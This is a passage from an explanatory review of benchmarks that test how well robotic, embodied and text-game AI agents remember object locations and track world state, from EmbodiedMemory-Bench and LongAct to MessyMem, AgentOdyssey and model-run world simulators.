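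Training a model specifically for robots didn't reliably help. RynnBrain-8B averaged 3.6% and RoboBrain2.5-8B averaged 20.0%, both below the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Google's Robotics-ER 1.5 did much better, scoring 52.4%, though it was tested on only a tenth of the episodes.

### Forgetting, or failing to act

These scores are only weak evidence of how well the models recognize objects, because the models received the history mainly as text. The text listed the robot's actions, what it acted on, whether each action worked and any notes about what was in view. The only image was the current one. On a sample of 800 episodes, Liang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 mini as many of the past images as would fit. The average input grew from about 42,000 tokens to 206,000, and average success fell from 36.6% to 26.2%. Success on objects seen in passing, where the images should have been most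 useful, fell from 58.0% to 40.0%.

Another experiment on the same sample separates memory from action. One version replaced the record that settled the task with an uninformative one. Another removed the whole history and gave the model only the fact it needed, such as where the phone was.

| Model and task | Full history | Deciding record removed | Only the needed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, seen in passing | 58.0% | 11.0% | 85.0% |
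| GPT-5.4 mini, moved or changed | 28.5% | 15.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, seen in passing | 37.5% | 8.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, moved or changed | 23.5% | 23.0% | 61.5% |

When GPT-5.4 mini had a moved object's current location, it completed the task about 85% of the time. Most of its failures with the full history therefore came from not picking out the latest location, rather than from being unable to carry out the task. Qwen3-VL-8B had both problems. It failed more than a third of the time even when it had the location, and on moved objects it did no better with the record that determined the answer than without it, so it apparently didn't use that record.

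Remembering a failed action is less useful by itself. When told only that a drawer was locked, GPT-5.4 mini completed 48.0% of the interaction-failure tasks. It still had to choose another drawer, and even the shortest solution took six of the eight allowed actions.

Liang and colleagues also built a memory system, Embodied-Memorizer, which stores each object's latest known location, a log of actions and their results, and a collection of captioned images. With it, GPT-5.4 mini's success on moved or changed objects rose from 25.8% to 58.1%. TeleMem, an existing memory system, scored higher on those episodes (72.0%) but completed only 4.2% of the interaction-failure tasks, compared with 19.0% for GPT-5.4 mini reading the full history. A memory system can evidently track objects' locations well but still lose what the robot learned by trying to open them.

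### Chores that take people more than 500 steps

A robot can fetch a phone in eight actions, but tidying a house takes more. In May 2026, Zhu, Guo and colleagues introduced a much longer test, called LongAct, in *When Robots Do the Chores*. In one of its 300 chores, the robot has to get a bedroom desk ready for studying by fetching a laptop, some coffee and a mug that holds writing utensils, and switching on the desk lamp. A chore has nine goals on average. People controlling the simulated robot usually need more than 500 steps, and agents often take more than 2,000.

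A checklist gives the required final location and state of each relevant object. The table shows the percentage of listed objects that met these requirements and the percentage of chores in which every listed object did. HoloMind is an agent system that the researchers built around existing models.

| Who or what did the chores | Objects as required | Whole chores completed |
|---|---|---|
| Person using a keyboard and mouse | 92.9% | 66.7% |
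| GPT-5 with HoloMind | 59.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 mini with HoloMind | 38.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with HoloMind | 24.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B with HoloMind | 7.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.7% | 0% |

These results are for detailed instructions. Agents did substantially worse with short requests, which left them to work out some of the goals themselves.

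The 16% completion rate is higher than it would be if objects failed independently. If a chore involved nine objects and each independently had a 59% chance of ending up right, the agent would complete fewer than 1% of chores. The failures must therefore cluster, with many in some chores and none in others.

### How HoloMind remembers a house

As the robot moves, HoloMind builds a three-dimensional map and a database of objects. Each entry contains photographs of the object from several angles, the space it occupies and a text label. When the robot sees an object, HoloMind checks whether a similar one is already stored at that position. If so, it merges the new view into that entry. Otherwise, it creates a new entry. This lets the robot treat two identical pens as separate objects and put them into a mug one after the other.

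When the robot needs "the mug by the sink", HoloMind compares the description numerically with the stored objects and selects the closest few. A vision-language model then uses their photographs to identify the one that matches. If none matches, HoloMind sends the robot to search for the object or to check places likely to contain it.

A separate *episodic memory* records what the robot is holding, where it is, which goals it has completed and what it has learned, for example that bread must be on a surface before the robot can slice it. HoloMind also has a planner that breaks the chore into goals, and a critic that checks each step and can trigger another attempt or a new plan.

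Zhu and colleagues removed some of these parts from the version that uses Qwen3-VL-32B. Without the critic, the share of objects that were as required fell from 51.2% to 29.2%. Without episodic memory, that share didn't change, but the robot needed 2,221 navigation steps instead of 1,692, probably because it repeated some of its exploration. They didn't remove the object map, so it's unclear how much of HoloMind's large advantage over the bare models comes from remembering where things are.

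The researchers also had a language model sort 301 failed checklist items by cause.

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The robot never discovered the object | 4.0% |
| HoloMind had stored the object but didn't recall it | 10.7% |
| It recalled only part of what it needed | 1.7% |
| It matched the request to the wrong object | 9.7% |
| It planned the chore badly | 27.7% |
| The robot failed to reach the right position or handle the object | 46.3% |

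Undiscovered objects are rare partly because LongAct's simulator gives the agent the exact outline and category of everything in view, along with its distance. Even so, more than a fifth of the failures involved an object that HoloMind had in memory but didn't retrieve properly. Nearly half came from moving and handling things, which better memory wouldn't directly fix.

One kind of error can also lead to another. In one episode, the robot put a book in the wrong place and didn't detect the mistake. When it went to pick up a second book, HoloMind's representation of the situation no longer matched the house. The critic couldn't resolve the conflict, and the chore stopped there.

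### What has improved since 2025

*FINDINGDORY* (Yadav, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tests models on video from a simulated home, where a scripted robot moved 2 to 11 objects around and recorded 400 to 3,500 frames. The model then received a request, such as to go to the object that the robot had handled right after another specified object. It had to choose a frame showing a position from which the robot could complete the request.

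GPT-4o chose correctly 27.3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 25.7%. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 scored between 13% and 16%. When a request named several destinations, all four models scored close to zero on most types of task and often gave the wrong number of frames.

All three causes contributed to missed objects. When Yadav and colleagues showed Gemini short clips of the robot handling objects, it named 67% of them correctly, counting synonyms as wrong. It could therefore recognize many more objects than it could find in the full video. Some attempts also failed because the robot didn't reach the chosen position. In a test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even the better of two navigation methods failed in about a quarter of the cases where the model's choices would have led to success.

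The other test, first released in May 2025, comes from *Beyond Needle(s) in the Embodied Haystack* (Kim and Ammanabrolu, 2026). Its recorded episodes average 627 steps and can exceed a million tokens. One question is where a dish sponge was before the robot put it on the counter. The correct answer is the garbage bin, where the robot picked it up at step 24, not the drawer, where it was at the end of the episode.

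Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 35.4% of the questions that depended on a single observation when it had only the images, and 83.0% when the record also included the robot's goals and actions in writing. On questions that required several observations, adding the written goals and actions raised its score from 37.1% to 62.7%.

Kim and Ammanabrolu also had models perform a final task in the live simulator, such as putting a tomato first seen at step 16 on a counter first seen at step 560. Their best version of Qwen2.5-VL, which they trained on such episodes, succeeded at 23.1% of the "go to" steps and 2.6% of the "pick up" steps. It never put an object down in the right place, because it rarely reached that step.

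The best agents can now do much more. Gemini 3 Flash finds about two-thirds of the objects seen in passing in EmbodiedMemory-Bench, and GPT-5 with HoloMind gets most of the objects right in chores with many goals. But the newer tests also give agents more help. EmbodiedMemory-Bench provides a written history, which made a large difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash in the haystack test, and LongAct provides perfect outlines of objects. These comparisons therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from better models. Google and OpenAI have also both released newer models than Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

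There is less evidence of progress in using long series of raw images. In 2025, Yadav and colleagues found that models without further training often did worse when given more video frames, and GPT-5.4 mini had the same problem in 2026. But training can help. A Qwen model trained on FindingDory tasks improved with longer videos and reached about 50% overall.

### Separating seeing from remembering

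The most direct way to measure recognition errors is to run the same search with and without them. *Searching in Space and Time* (Chen, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called STARBench. A robot patrols a simulated apartment for three to six days, recording 1,200 to 1,500 observations a day. It then has 20 steps to fetch an object, such as "the book that was on the desk yesterday". The object may have moved since.

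The agent, STAR, uses OpenAI's o3 to choose at each step whether to search the robot's memory or act in the apartment, for example by driving to a table or opening a drawer. One version of the memory used the simulator's correct object labels, and the other used descriptions from vision models. Both versions used the simulator's object outlines during the search, so any difference in their results comes from recognition errors made while the robot was forming its memories.

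The table shows the results for objects hidden inside furniture, with 18 tasks of each type.

| How the request identifies the object | Correct labels | Realistic perception |
|---|---|---|
| Its kind, such as a book | 67% | 67% |
| A property, such as its color | 50% | 61% |
| Where it is | 50% | 50% |
| Where it was at some earlier time | 61% | 28% |
| Where it usually is | 61% | 44% |
| Average | 58% | 50% |

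Even with correct labels, STAR failed 42% of the time, so most of its failures had a cause other than wrong labels. It may have retrieved the wrong memory, searched badly or run out of steps. Realistic perception lowered the average by only eight points, and most of the loss came from requests about the past. This makes sense, because a robot can correct a mistake about the present by looking again, but it can't observe the past again. With so few tasks, only the largest difference, from 11 successes to 5, is large enough to be informative. The higher score for properties under realistic perception is a difference of two tasks and is probably due to chance.

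Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler agent that consulted its memory and then tried once to fetch the object. It averaged 31% with correct labels and 18% with realistic perception. STAR's ability to check a memory against the apartment and try again therefore improved performance much more than correct labels did.

The gap was smaller on a real robot in a mock apartment, where STAR succeeded in 35 of 54 trials and the simpler agent in 31. A trial counted as a success if the robot led a person to the right place, so the trials didn't test whether it could pick up the object.

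### Three hours without a memory reset

Most of these tests clear the robot's memory after each episode. *MessyMem* (Banwasi, Muckelroy and colleagues, 2026) instead runs 25 tasks in a row, over more than three hours, in a simulated kitchen with ten cabinets and more than 60 objects and fixtures. The robot has to find a mug it put away earlier, match a cup to one it saw before, and recall which objects were stored together.

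The MessyMem system maintains a map of objects and their positions. After each action, a vision-language model adds notes about what the action revealed, such as the contents of a cabinet. The system also saves photographs and links them to the objects on the map.

The notes help prevent the model from forming a false memory after a failed action. If a drawer stays shut, the robot may have missed the handle, or the drawer may be locked. Photographs taken before and after the attempt look much the same in both cases, so the model also examines frames taken while the robot was pulling. If the gripper held the handle and the drawer didn't move, the model records the drawer as locked and the robot looks elsewhere. If the gripper missed, the robot can try again.

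Banwasi and colleagues ran the whole sequence 50 times with each version of the memory. All versions used the same planning model, vision software and movement skills. The scores measure average progress through the tasks.

| Memory | Progress on the 25 tasks |
|---|---|
| Map, notes and photographs (complete MessyMem) | 80.0% |
| Map and notes | 65.2% |
| RoboEXP, an earlier system based on a map of objects | 51.1% |
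| Map only | 49.1% |
| Map and photographs | 47.9% |
| Photographs without a map, in the style of a system called MemER | 1.8% |

Photographs added about 15 points when the robot also had notes, but nothing when it had only the map. They were useful for details that the map left out. For example, the map might record that a cabinet contained a cereal box, while a photograph showed whether it was Froot Loops or the similar-looking Trix.

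Photographs without a map were almost useless, partly because the robot couldn't work out from them where to go. The score was still only 0.7% when the researchers added the positions of cabinets and other fixtures. Banwasi and colleagues attribute the low score to the MemER-style memory's bias toward recent images, which made older evidence hard to find.

By the end of a run, MessyMem had typically saved 9,669 photographs. To choose among them, a model first reads a text catalog and shortlists images, then looks at small versions of them and passes a few to the planner at full size. Selection took a median of 8.6 seconds, and the evidence it found was typically about an hour old. This selection process may explain why photographs helped here, while filling GPT-5.4 mini's input with past images worsened its performance.

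MessyMem also ran on a real robot, in much shorter tasks. In five trials, the robot searched three office drawers for scissors, went to a cup labeled "John", and then found a game controller. It completed every task with the full memory. Without photographs, it went to the right cup in only three of the five trials.

In the simulated tasks, the skill for picking up objects used their true positions, which made the tasks easier. MessyMem looks only for kinds of objects on a preset list, so it may never map an unexpected object, although the object may still appear in a photograph. Its notes cover only what the robot's own actions reveal. If a person moves a mug to another cabinet, MessyMem will keep the old location until the robot looks again.

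## Long games: playing well and knowing where things are

A text adventure describes a place in prose, waits for the player to type a command such as "take lamp", and then describes the result. Because the player receives only text, visual recognition errors can't occur. But the games are long, and a player who loses track of an object may not find out until much later.

In a text adventure, the player reads only about the current room, so an agent has to remember the rooms it has seen, the passages between them and whatever it left behind. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a test that uses 25 classic Infocom games, includes a case in which the player must drop objects to fit through a chimney. The game doesn't mention those objects again until the player goes back. Many adventures also have dead ends, where an earlier mistake has made the game impossible to finish and the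 player gets no warning.

### Strong on synthetic games, weak on Zork

In April 2025, Cui, Yuan and colleagues released *TALES*, a suite of 122 games from five collections, and ran 34 models on it. Four of the collections are synthetic, including TextWorld, which has cooking games, and ALFWorld, which has household chores. The fifth, Jericho, contains 54 games that people wrote for human players, including Zork I. The table shows the best average scores in the paper and those of OpenAI's o3, which leads Microsoft's later scoreboard for the suite.

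| Collection | Average steps in a full solution | Best score, April 2025 | o3, later scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| TextWorldExpress | 33 | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| ALFWorld | 6 | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 42 | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Jericho | 87 | 13.4% | 15.7% |

Part of the gap comes from a limit of 100 steps per game. Some Jericho games take more than 500 steps, and even a player who followed the solutions would earn only 57% of the points in the first 100 steps. Still, o3 earned little more than a quarter of what that player would.

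The scoreboard lists no model from after mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how current ones perform. On the Infocom games in TextQuests, GPT-5 scored 37.8% without clues and 71.2% with them, which suggests that it often failed because it couldn't solve a puzzle, not because it had forgotten where something was.

There is some evidence of progress since then. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* (James, 2026) describes a homemade game with ten rooms, one of which rotates. The player has to find a crank handle, carry it to another room to turn the rotating one, and collect three keys for the final door. James began writing about the benchmark in April 2026, and the first agent to solve it, that summer, used Claude Opus 5. It is a single small game, but James wrote it from scratch. Models have probably trained on transcripts of Zork I, as Affine Layer points out in an account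 of its own tests on that game, so they may know where the lamp is without having looked.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues wrote a much simpler game in which the player receives a list of commands at the start and must repeat them in order, restarting after any mistake. Nothing is hidden, and the player just has to remember its place in the list, but only nine of the 34 models did well on the hardest version. Scores on this game correlated strongly (0.83) with progress in the rest of the suite, so some models may do badly at adventures because they can't follow any long sequence reliably.

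Cui and colleagues also give an invented example in which an agent tries to pick up some lead, doesn't notice that it has failed, and later tries to use the lead. The score shows only that the agent got stuck, not that it was wrong about its inventory, so researchers have to ask agents what they believe.

### Questions about the agent's own game

*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with questions about games they have just played. It uses 15 Jericho games and Crafter, a survival game in which the agent sees images. The agent plays for up to 200 steps while a program logs its actions, location, inventory, score and everything the game shows it.

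The questions come from templates, which are small programs. Each template picks one or more steps from the log, fills in a question and computes the answer from the game's own data, so no person or model judge has to work it out. One template produces questions about which of two places was closer to the agent at a certain step, and another produces questions about what the agent was carrying. Some questions have a false premise, such as "When did the agent first get a sword?" when it never had one, and the correct reply is "not answerable". A playthrough yields about 80 questions.

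The table separates questions about the map and the inventory from recall of single facts, such as what the agent did at step 40. In the rows marked "history", the model answered from the record of its game. A-MEM is a memory system that stores linked notes. All figures are for the text games.

| Who answered | Simple recall | Map | Inventory | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, history | 76.7% | 34.5% | 57.6% | 49.7% |
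| GPT-5.1, A-MEM | 51.4% | 46.0% | 63.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, history | 49.0% | 46.2% | 38.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, A-MEM | 66.9% | 43.5% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
| People with the log open | 80.6% | 54.9% | 47.4% | 65.6% |

GPT-5.1 got almost the same overall score with and without A-MEM, but with A-MEM it did better on the map and much worse on simple recall. The questions are also hard for people. Given a minute per question, the 11 volunteers answered 65.6% correctly when they could consult the log, but only 23.2% from memory.

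In Crafter, GPT-5.1 correctly answered only 17.6% of the spatial questions from its history. These questions often require an exact route, and one agent got a question about the nearest lake wrong partly because it was off by one step. Another mistake resembles the one with the lead. When asked how many times it had successfully collected wood, an agent answered 20, the number of times it had tried, instead of 5.

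Even the text-game questions about the map and inventory don't quite measure whether an agent knows where things are. The map questions are about rooms, for example how many moves apart they are or where a series of moves leads. The inventory questions are about what the agent carried and where it gained the most items. No template covers where an object is after the agent has put it down, so an agent could forget that it left its lantern in a cellar, and the quiz wouldn't detect this.

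A model can also answer questions about a game well while playing it badly. GPT-5.1's two best quiz results, 55.8% and 52.9%, came from The Awakening and Reverberations, where it scored no points. In Zork III, where it earned its largest share of the available points (3 out of 7), it answered 45.7% correctly. This may be partly because an agent that makes little progress has less to remember. GPT-5.1 visited only 6 of the 46 locations in The Awakening. Across all the games, however, Li and colleagues found no consistent link between how much an agent explored and how well it answered.

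### Where did you drop it?

*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing object tracking. It uses language models to generate new adventures, so an agent can't rely on a walkthrough from its training data. The main game, Remnant, has 18 areas, 83 kinds of object and a quest with 24 stages. The world also changes on its own, as other characters act and food grows back. Objects can matter long after someone drops them. In one run, at step 169, the agent picked up a wooden dagger that had been on the ground since step 89.

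In AgentOdyssey, the agent answers multiple-choice questions about its own run after up to 500 steps. One kind, according to the project's *Evaluation Metrics* documentation, is "where did you drop this object?" A program takes the correct answer from the game's records and the wrong options from parts of the game that the agent didn't interact with. The questions may therefore be easier than they look, because an agent that remembers which rooms it has visited could rule out the wrong options without remembering where it dropped anything.

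The question is also about a past event, not the current world state. In Ana and Ben's house, an agent asked where it put the keys should answer "drawer 2", even though they are now in a coat pocket. A full test of tracking would have to cover both where the agent put an object and where the object is now.

The table compares memory scores with progress through Remnant. The memory scores combine questions about dropped objects, places visited, objects made or acquired, characters defeated and the order of actions, so they don't show how often an agent knew where it had dropped something.

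| Player | Memory questions | Quest stages completed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Not tested | 9 |
| GPT-5, full history | 91.8% | 3 |
| GPT-5, retrieved and recent steps | 46.5% | 2 |
| GPT-5, retrieved steps only | 70.9% | 1 |
| GPT-5, five most recent steps | 58.7% | 1 |
| GPT-5, no memory | 20.8% | 0 |

With its full history, GPT-5 answered almost every memory question correctly but completed only a third as many stages as a person. When it had recent steps as well as retrieved ones, it completed one more stage than with retrieved steps alone, although its memory score was 24 points lower. Here too, the agent with the better memory score had done less, acquiring 6 kinds of object compared with 13 for the agent that also had recent steps. Memory scores from single runs are also unreliable. In three runs with retrieved steps only, GPT-5 completed one stage each time, but its memory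 score ranged from 61.4% to 84.0%.

The agents' behavior helps explain why memory wasn't enough. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often left behind objects that the current stage of the quest didn't require, even though they would need some of them later to make something important. They sometimes lost track of objects they had seen, or searched elsewhere for an object that was in their current area. Some kept trying to enter places that were off limits during a fight, even when earlier error messages were still in their context. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the models on Remnant, but worse than the human player.

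Results vary greatly between games. GPT-5 with its full history completed all 17 stages of a simpler game, Mark, in 192 steps, but only 2 of 21 stages in another, Robot Kingdom. Its average over six games was 47.7%.

Mark also produced the opposite mismatch, an agent that played fairly well but answered badly. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on its own experience as it played and gave it a record of its most recent steps. It completed 7 stages but answered 5.1% of the memory questions correctly. The same model with retrieved steps and no training completed 1 stage and answered 30.4% correctly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training damaged the model's general language ability. The trained model may therefore have scored low because it could no longer answer questions properly, whatever it knew about the game.

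### Completing tasks without learning the layout

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, January 2026) presents a test designed to separate what agents know from what they can do. The test uses 30 TextWorld environments, the largest with 16 to 20 rooms and about 30 objects. An agent first carries out short tasks, such as fetching a can of cola, that together are meant to take it through as much of the environment as possible.

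The agent then takes a quiz on where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether containers and doors are open or locked. A program checks the agent's history before setting each reference answer. If an apple is in a chest the agent never opened, the correct answer to "Is the apple in the chest?" is "N/A".

These are the results without any added memory system.

| Model | Tasks completed | Location questions | All questions |
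|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 62.5% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 68.4% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 62.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 63.4% | 58.6% |

Qwen3-32B completed only half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 but did about equally well on object locations and had the best overall quiz score. GLM-4.6 showed the reverse pattern in the smallest environments, where it completed every task but answered only 58% of the quiz questions correctly. In the largest environments, it completed 43% of the tasks, while its quiz score fell only to 51%.

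An agent can fetch the cola without noticing a key on a table along the way. It can also know where things are and still plan badly, as in ALFWorld.

The "N/A" rule makes the comparison between models less certain. Qwen3-32B failed more tasks, so it may have seen less of each environment, and "N/A" may have been the correct answer to more of its questions. If it was good at recognizing what it hadn't seen, that could have raised its score. That ability is useful, but it is different from knowing where the objects are.

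The rule also complicates Liu and colleagues' main explanation for the low scores, that agents explore too little. All four models did worst on questions about properties such as whether a box is locked, scoring between 28% and 44%. An agent has to try the box to find out, but one that never tried could still get the point by answering "N/A". Too little exploration can therefore explain why an agent doesn't know the answer, but the agent loses the point only if it also guesses.

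The quiz mainly tests memory of a layout. Its answers are fixed facts about each environment, and each task takes only about five or six actions if done efficiently, so the quiz doesn't show whether an agent would notice that an object had moved since the agent last saw it.

### Pokémon and the problem of notes

Keeping the full history worked best in AgentOdyssey, but it uses many tokens because the model has to reread the history at every step. GPT-5 used an average of about 52,000 tokens per step in Remnant, or about 26 million over 500 steps. In a much longer game, an agent eventually has to discard or condense some of its history and rely on summaries or notes.

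The best-known examples are the 2025 runs in which Claude and Gemini played Pokémon. Phan and colleagues point out that such runs often depended on custom software, including tools that summarized the history, found paths or provided a notepad. This makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from the model. A pathfinding tool can get an agent through a cave that the model couldn't have mapped. A summary can also cause a failure if it leaves out the location of an object that the model had noted correctly.

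More recent models still have trouble learning from long experience, even when they can take notes. The research group Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play part of the card game Earthborne Rangers 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and their goal was to score as high as possible in the last fifth of the playthroughs. They barely improved and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. The game tests learning and strategy more than object locations, so the low scores don't show that the models forgot where things were.

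In Epoch AI's standard setup, software condenses the agent's context when it reaches 250,000 tokens, and notes are the only way to keep specific information after that. Epoch AI found a significant benefit from a higher limit only for the Claude Fable models. For those models, at least, the longer history probably contained useful information missing from their notes.

Notes can also be wrong, like the ones that led GPT-4o onto dangerous squares in Sun and Zhang's ice game. If an agent sees a key in the cellar but writes "key: attic", it can notice the mistake while the original description is still in its context. Once the software has removed that description, the agent may have no reason to doubt the note until it goes to the attic and finds no key.

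## When the model keeps the world's records

In the text adventures described so far, ordinary software keeps track of the world. An agent that forgets where it left its lantern can go back and find it, because the program still records the lantern as being in the cellar. If a language model runs the game instead, its mistakes change the world itself. Researchers still want models to do this job, because writing a simulator by hand is slow, and an agent could practice in a simulated shop or office without affecting the real one.

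### One step of a text game

The first measurements of this ability date from 2024. For *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) recorded 76,369 steps from 31 small text games about everyday science. Each record contains the complete world state before and after an action, written as a structured list of objects and their properties. GPT-4 received the earlier state, the action and, in most versions of the test, the game's rules, and had to produce the later state.

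When a player turns on a sink with a cup in it, the direct effect is that the sink is on, and the world then changes by itself as water fills the cup. On steps where something changed, GPT-4 predicted the direct effects correctly at most 77.1% of the time and the world's own changes at most 49.7%. It tended to predict the direct effect but leave the cup empty. Its best score for predicting everything together was 59.9%. It handled simple on-or-off properties well but often got temperatures and other calculated values wrong. Four of the researchers tried a sample of steps from the five games where GPT-4 did worst, chosen so that GPT-4 would get about half right, and they got 80% right.

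GPT-4 started each step from the correct previous state, but a model that runs a whole game has to build on its own last answer. At 59.9% accuracy per step, that model would get ten steps in a row right 0.6% of the time, assuming that every step changes something and that errors are independent.

Training on a particular game makes a large difference. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., December 2025) tested how well models predict the next reply in ALFWorld, a household-chores game. Given three worked examples, seven general-purpose models reproduced the reply exactly 56.9% (GPT-4o) to 77.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the time. After training on 40,000 recorded episodes, Qwen2.5-7B did so 99.87% of the time. At that rate, about 96% of 30-step episodes would have no errors. Part of the gap may come from phrasing, since an exact match requires the game's own wording. The models received a full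 description of the house at the start, including the contents of closed drawers, so they didn't have to invent anything.

### The courier, the card and the gate

A story with several characters is harder to keep track of than a house where only the agent moves things. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced WorldAgent-Benchmark, in which a model reads a continuing story and must turn it into changes to an explicit world.

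In one example, a courier carries a card to the east gate, where a guard uses it to open the gate. A model might read that both characters have arrived and record only that the gate is open. The gate's state would be correct, but the courier would still be listed as having the card, and the next player to ask where it is would get the wrong answer. The model might also record every event but in the wrong order, with the gate opening before the guard has the card.

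The model receives the story one round at a time. It has tools to look up the world's records, create objects and trigger changes. Each change can alter at most one fact, such as who holds the card. A program called the engine stores the world state and rejects badly formed changes. Unlike the program that checks actions in WorldLines, the engine doesn't enforce common sense, so it would let the gate open without a card.

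Before any model ran, the researchers listed what should happen in each round. They calculate two scores from this list:

completion = (events that happened + structures built + prohibitions respected) / (all listed events, structures and prohibitions)

relation = (relations satisfied) / (all listed relations)

A *structure* is something the model must create before using it, such as the card itself or the ability to open a gate. A *relation* connects events, for example by requiring that one come before another or that two overlap. A failed relation doesn't lower the completion score.

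Suppose the list for the gate contains only four events and three relations. The courier arrives, the guard takes the card, the guard uses it, and the gate opens, and each event must come before the next. The scores would then be as follows.

| What the model records | Completion | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| All four events in order | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| All four events, but the gate opens first | 4/4 | 2/3 |
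| Everything except the guard taking the card | 3/4 | 1/3 |

The test has a separate category for causal relations, but a program checks only that the causes and the effect all happened and that each cause ended before the effect began. It doesn't check whether the gate opened because of the card. A model judge first matches the recorded changes to events, so its mistakes affect both scores.

### Getting the events but losing the connections

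Chen and colleagues compared eight models on nine stories, each at three levels of difficulty.

| Model | Completion | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.813 | 0.738 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.752 | 0.574 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.744 | 0.580 |
| Qwen-3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 0.627 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.734 | 0.543 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.709 | 0.546 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.704 | 0.512 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.692 | 0.516 |

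This list includes no Claude model and nothing from OpenAI's GPT-6 series. Without these, the strongest public models, the results can't show how well the best available model would do. The researchers chose the nine stories from a set of 31 partly because those stories separated the first three models well, so the differences among those three may look larger than they would with a random selection.

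At the easiest level, the model receives the object types, the objects and the possible actions. At the middle level, it has to define the actions. At the hardest, it gets only a map and must create everything else. The story and the required relations are the same at every level. Averaged over the eight models, the share of causal relations satisfied fell from 0.683 at the easiest level to 0.356 at the hardest, the largest fall of any component.

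Chen and colleagues interpret this as a failure to organize events correctly, but omitted events could account for much of it. In the gate example, leaving out one event broke two relations. If a model records each event 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will record an effect and both of its causes only 34% of the time, even if it never gets the order wrong. The 70% is realistic, since the three models that ran all 31 stories had average completion scores between 0.66 and 0.72 at the hardest level.

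Both scores also tended to fall from round to round within a story. Averages can hide near-total failure on a single story. The largest of the nine stories has 287 scored events, and at the middle level GLM 5.3 Flash completed only 4% of what it required, while DeepSeek v4.1 Flash completed 67% and Qwen-3.8 Flash 74%.

### Predicting the world with and without feedback

In the benchmark's other half, a program runs the world by fixed rules instead, and the model predicts what will change. The six settings include a leaking space station and a town just before an outbreak.

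A prediction counts as correct only if it names the right fact and its exact new value. The score, called F1, is twice the number of correct predictions divided by the sum of predicted and actual changes. If ten facts change and a model predicts eight changes, six of them correctly, it scores 12/18, or 0.67. Missed changes and invented ones both lower the score.

In one version, the model predicts what happens over successive stretches of time without ever learning whether it was right. In another, it controls a character, predicts everything that will change before its next decision, and then sees what happened. The table shows how the average score changed over an episode.

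| What the model has to work with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules, no feedback | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| General descriptions, no feedback | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| General descriptions, feedback after each action | 0.43 | 0.39 |

With feedback, accuracy stayed nearly flat because the model could start each prediction from up-to-date information and had to predict only as far as the next decision.

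The models did much worse when they had to predict further ahead, even with feedback. When they proposed a plan and predicted the state of the world 48 time units later, the average score was about 0.15, and the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 0.225. Predicting the results of a plan appears to be a different skill from keeping a record up to date.

The decline from 0.68 to 0.44 is better evidence that errors build up than the drop to 0.04, because the models that declined to 0.44 had the detailed rules. The general descriptions leave out some of the numbers in the rules, so a model has to guess the exact result. Without feedback, models given these descriptions were much better at predicting which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50, depending on the model) than at predicting the resulting values (0.03 to 0.15).

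### The tissue box that never left the agent's hand

When a model simulates a world for an agent, the agent has no independent way to notice the model's mistakes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes an ALFWorld episode that shows how far a single error can spread. The agent had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table, and by turn 17 it was holding tissue box 2.

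The simulator in this episode used *direct prompting*, in which a model reads a description of the environment and the transcript so far, then writes the game's next reply. The researchers later replayed the agent's commands in the real game.

| Turn | Agent's command | Simulated result | Result in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Put box 2 on the coffee table | Box 2 is on the table | Nothing happens, because the game doesn't accept this command |
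| 19 | Take box 3 from the dresser | The agent is holding box 3 | Nothing happens, because the agent is still holding box 2 |
| 21 | Put box 3 on the coffee table | Box 3 is on the table and the task is complete | Nothing happens, and the task is incomplete |

Only the reply at turn 17 was a new mistake. The later replies followed logically from it, since an agent that has put down one box can pick up another. Someone checking the simulated transcript for contradictions wouldn't find any here, even though both boxes were in the wrong place.

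Long and colleagues designed Trace2Env to prevent this. It uses a model to compile a *worldbook* from recordings of earlier sessions in the real environment. The worldbook contains rules, examples and a list of the kinds of fact to track. During an episode, the simulating model consults the worldbook and a separate record of the current state, then proposes a reply and any changes to the record. A program checks those changes before saving them. The record is useful when an action has no visible result. For example, deleting a file may print nothing, but a later attempt to open that file has to fail.

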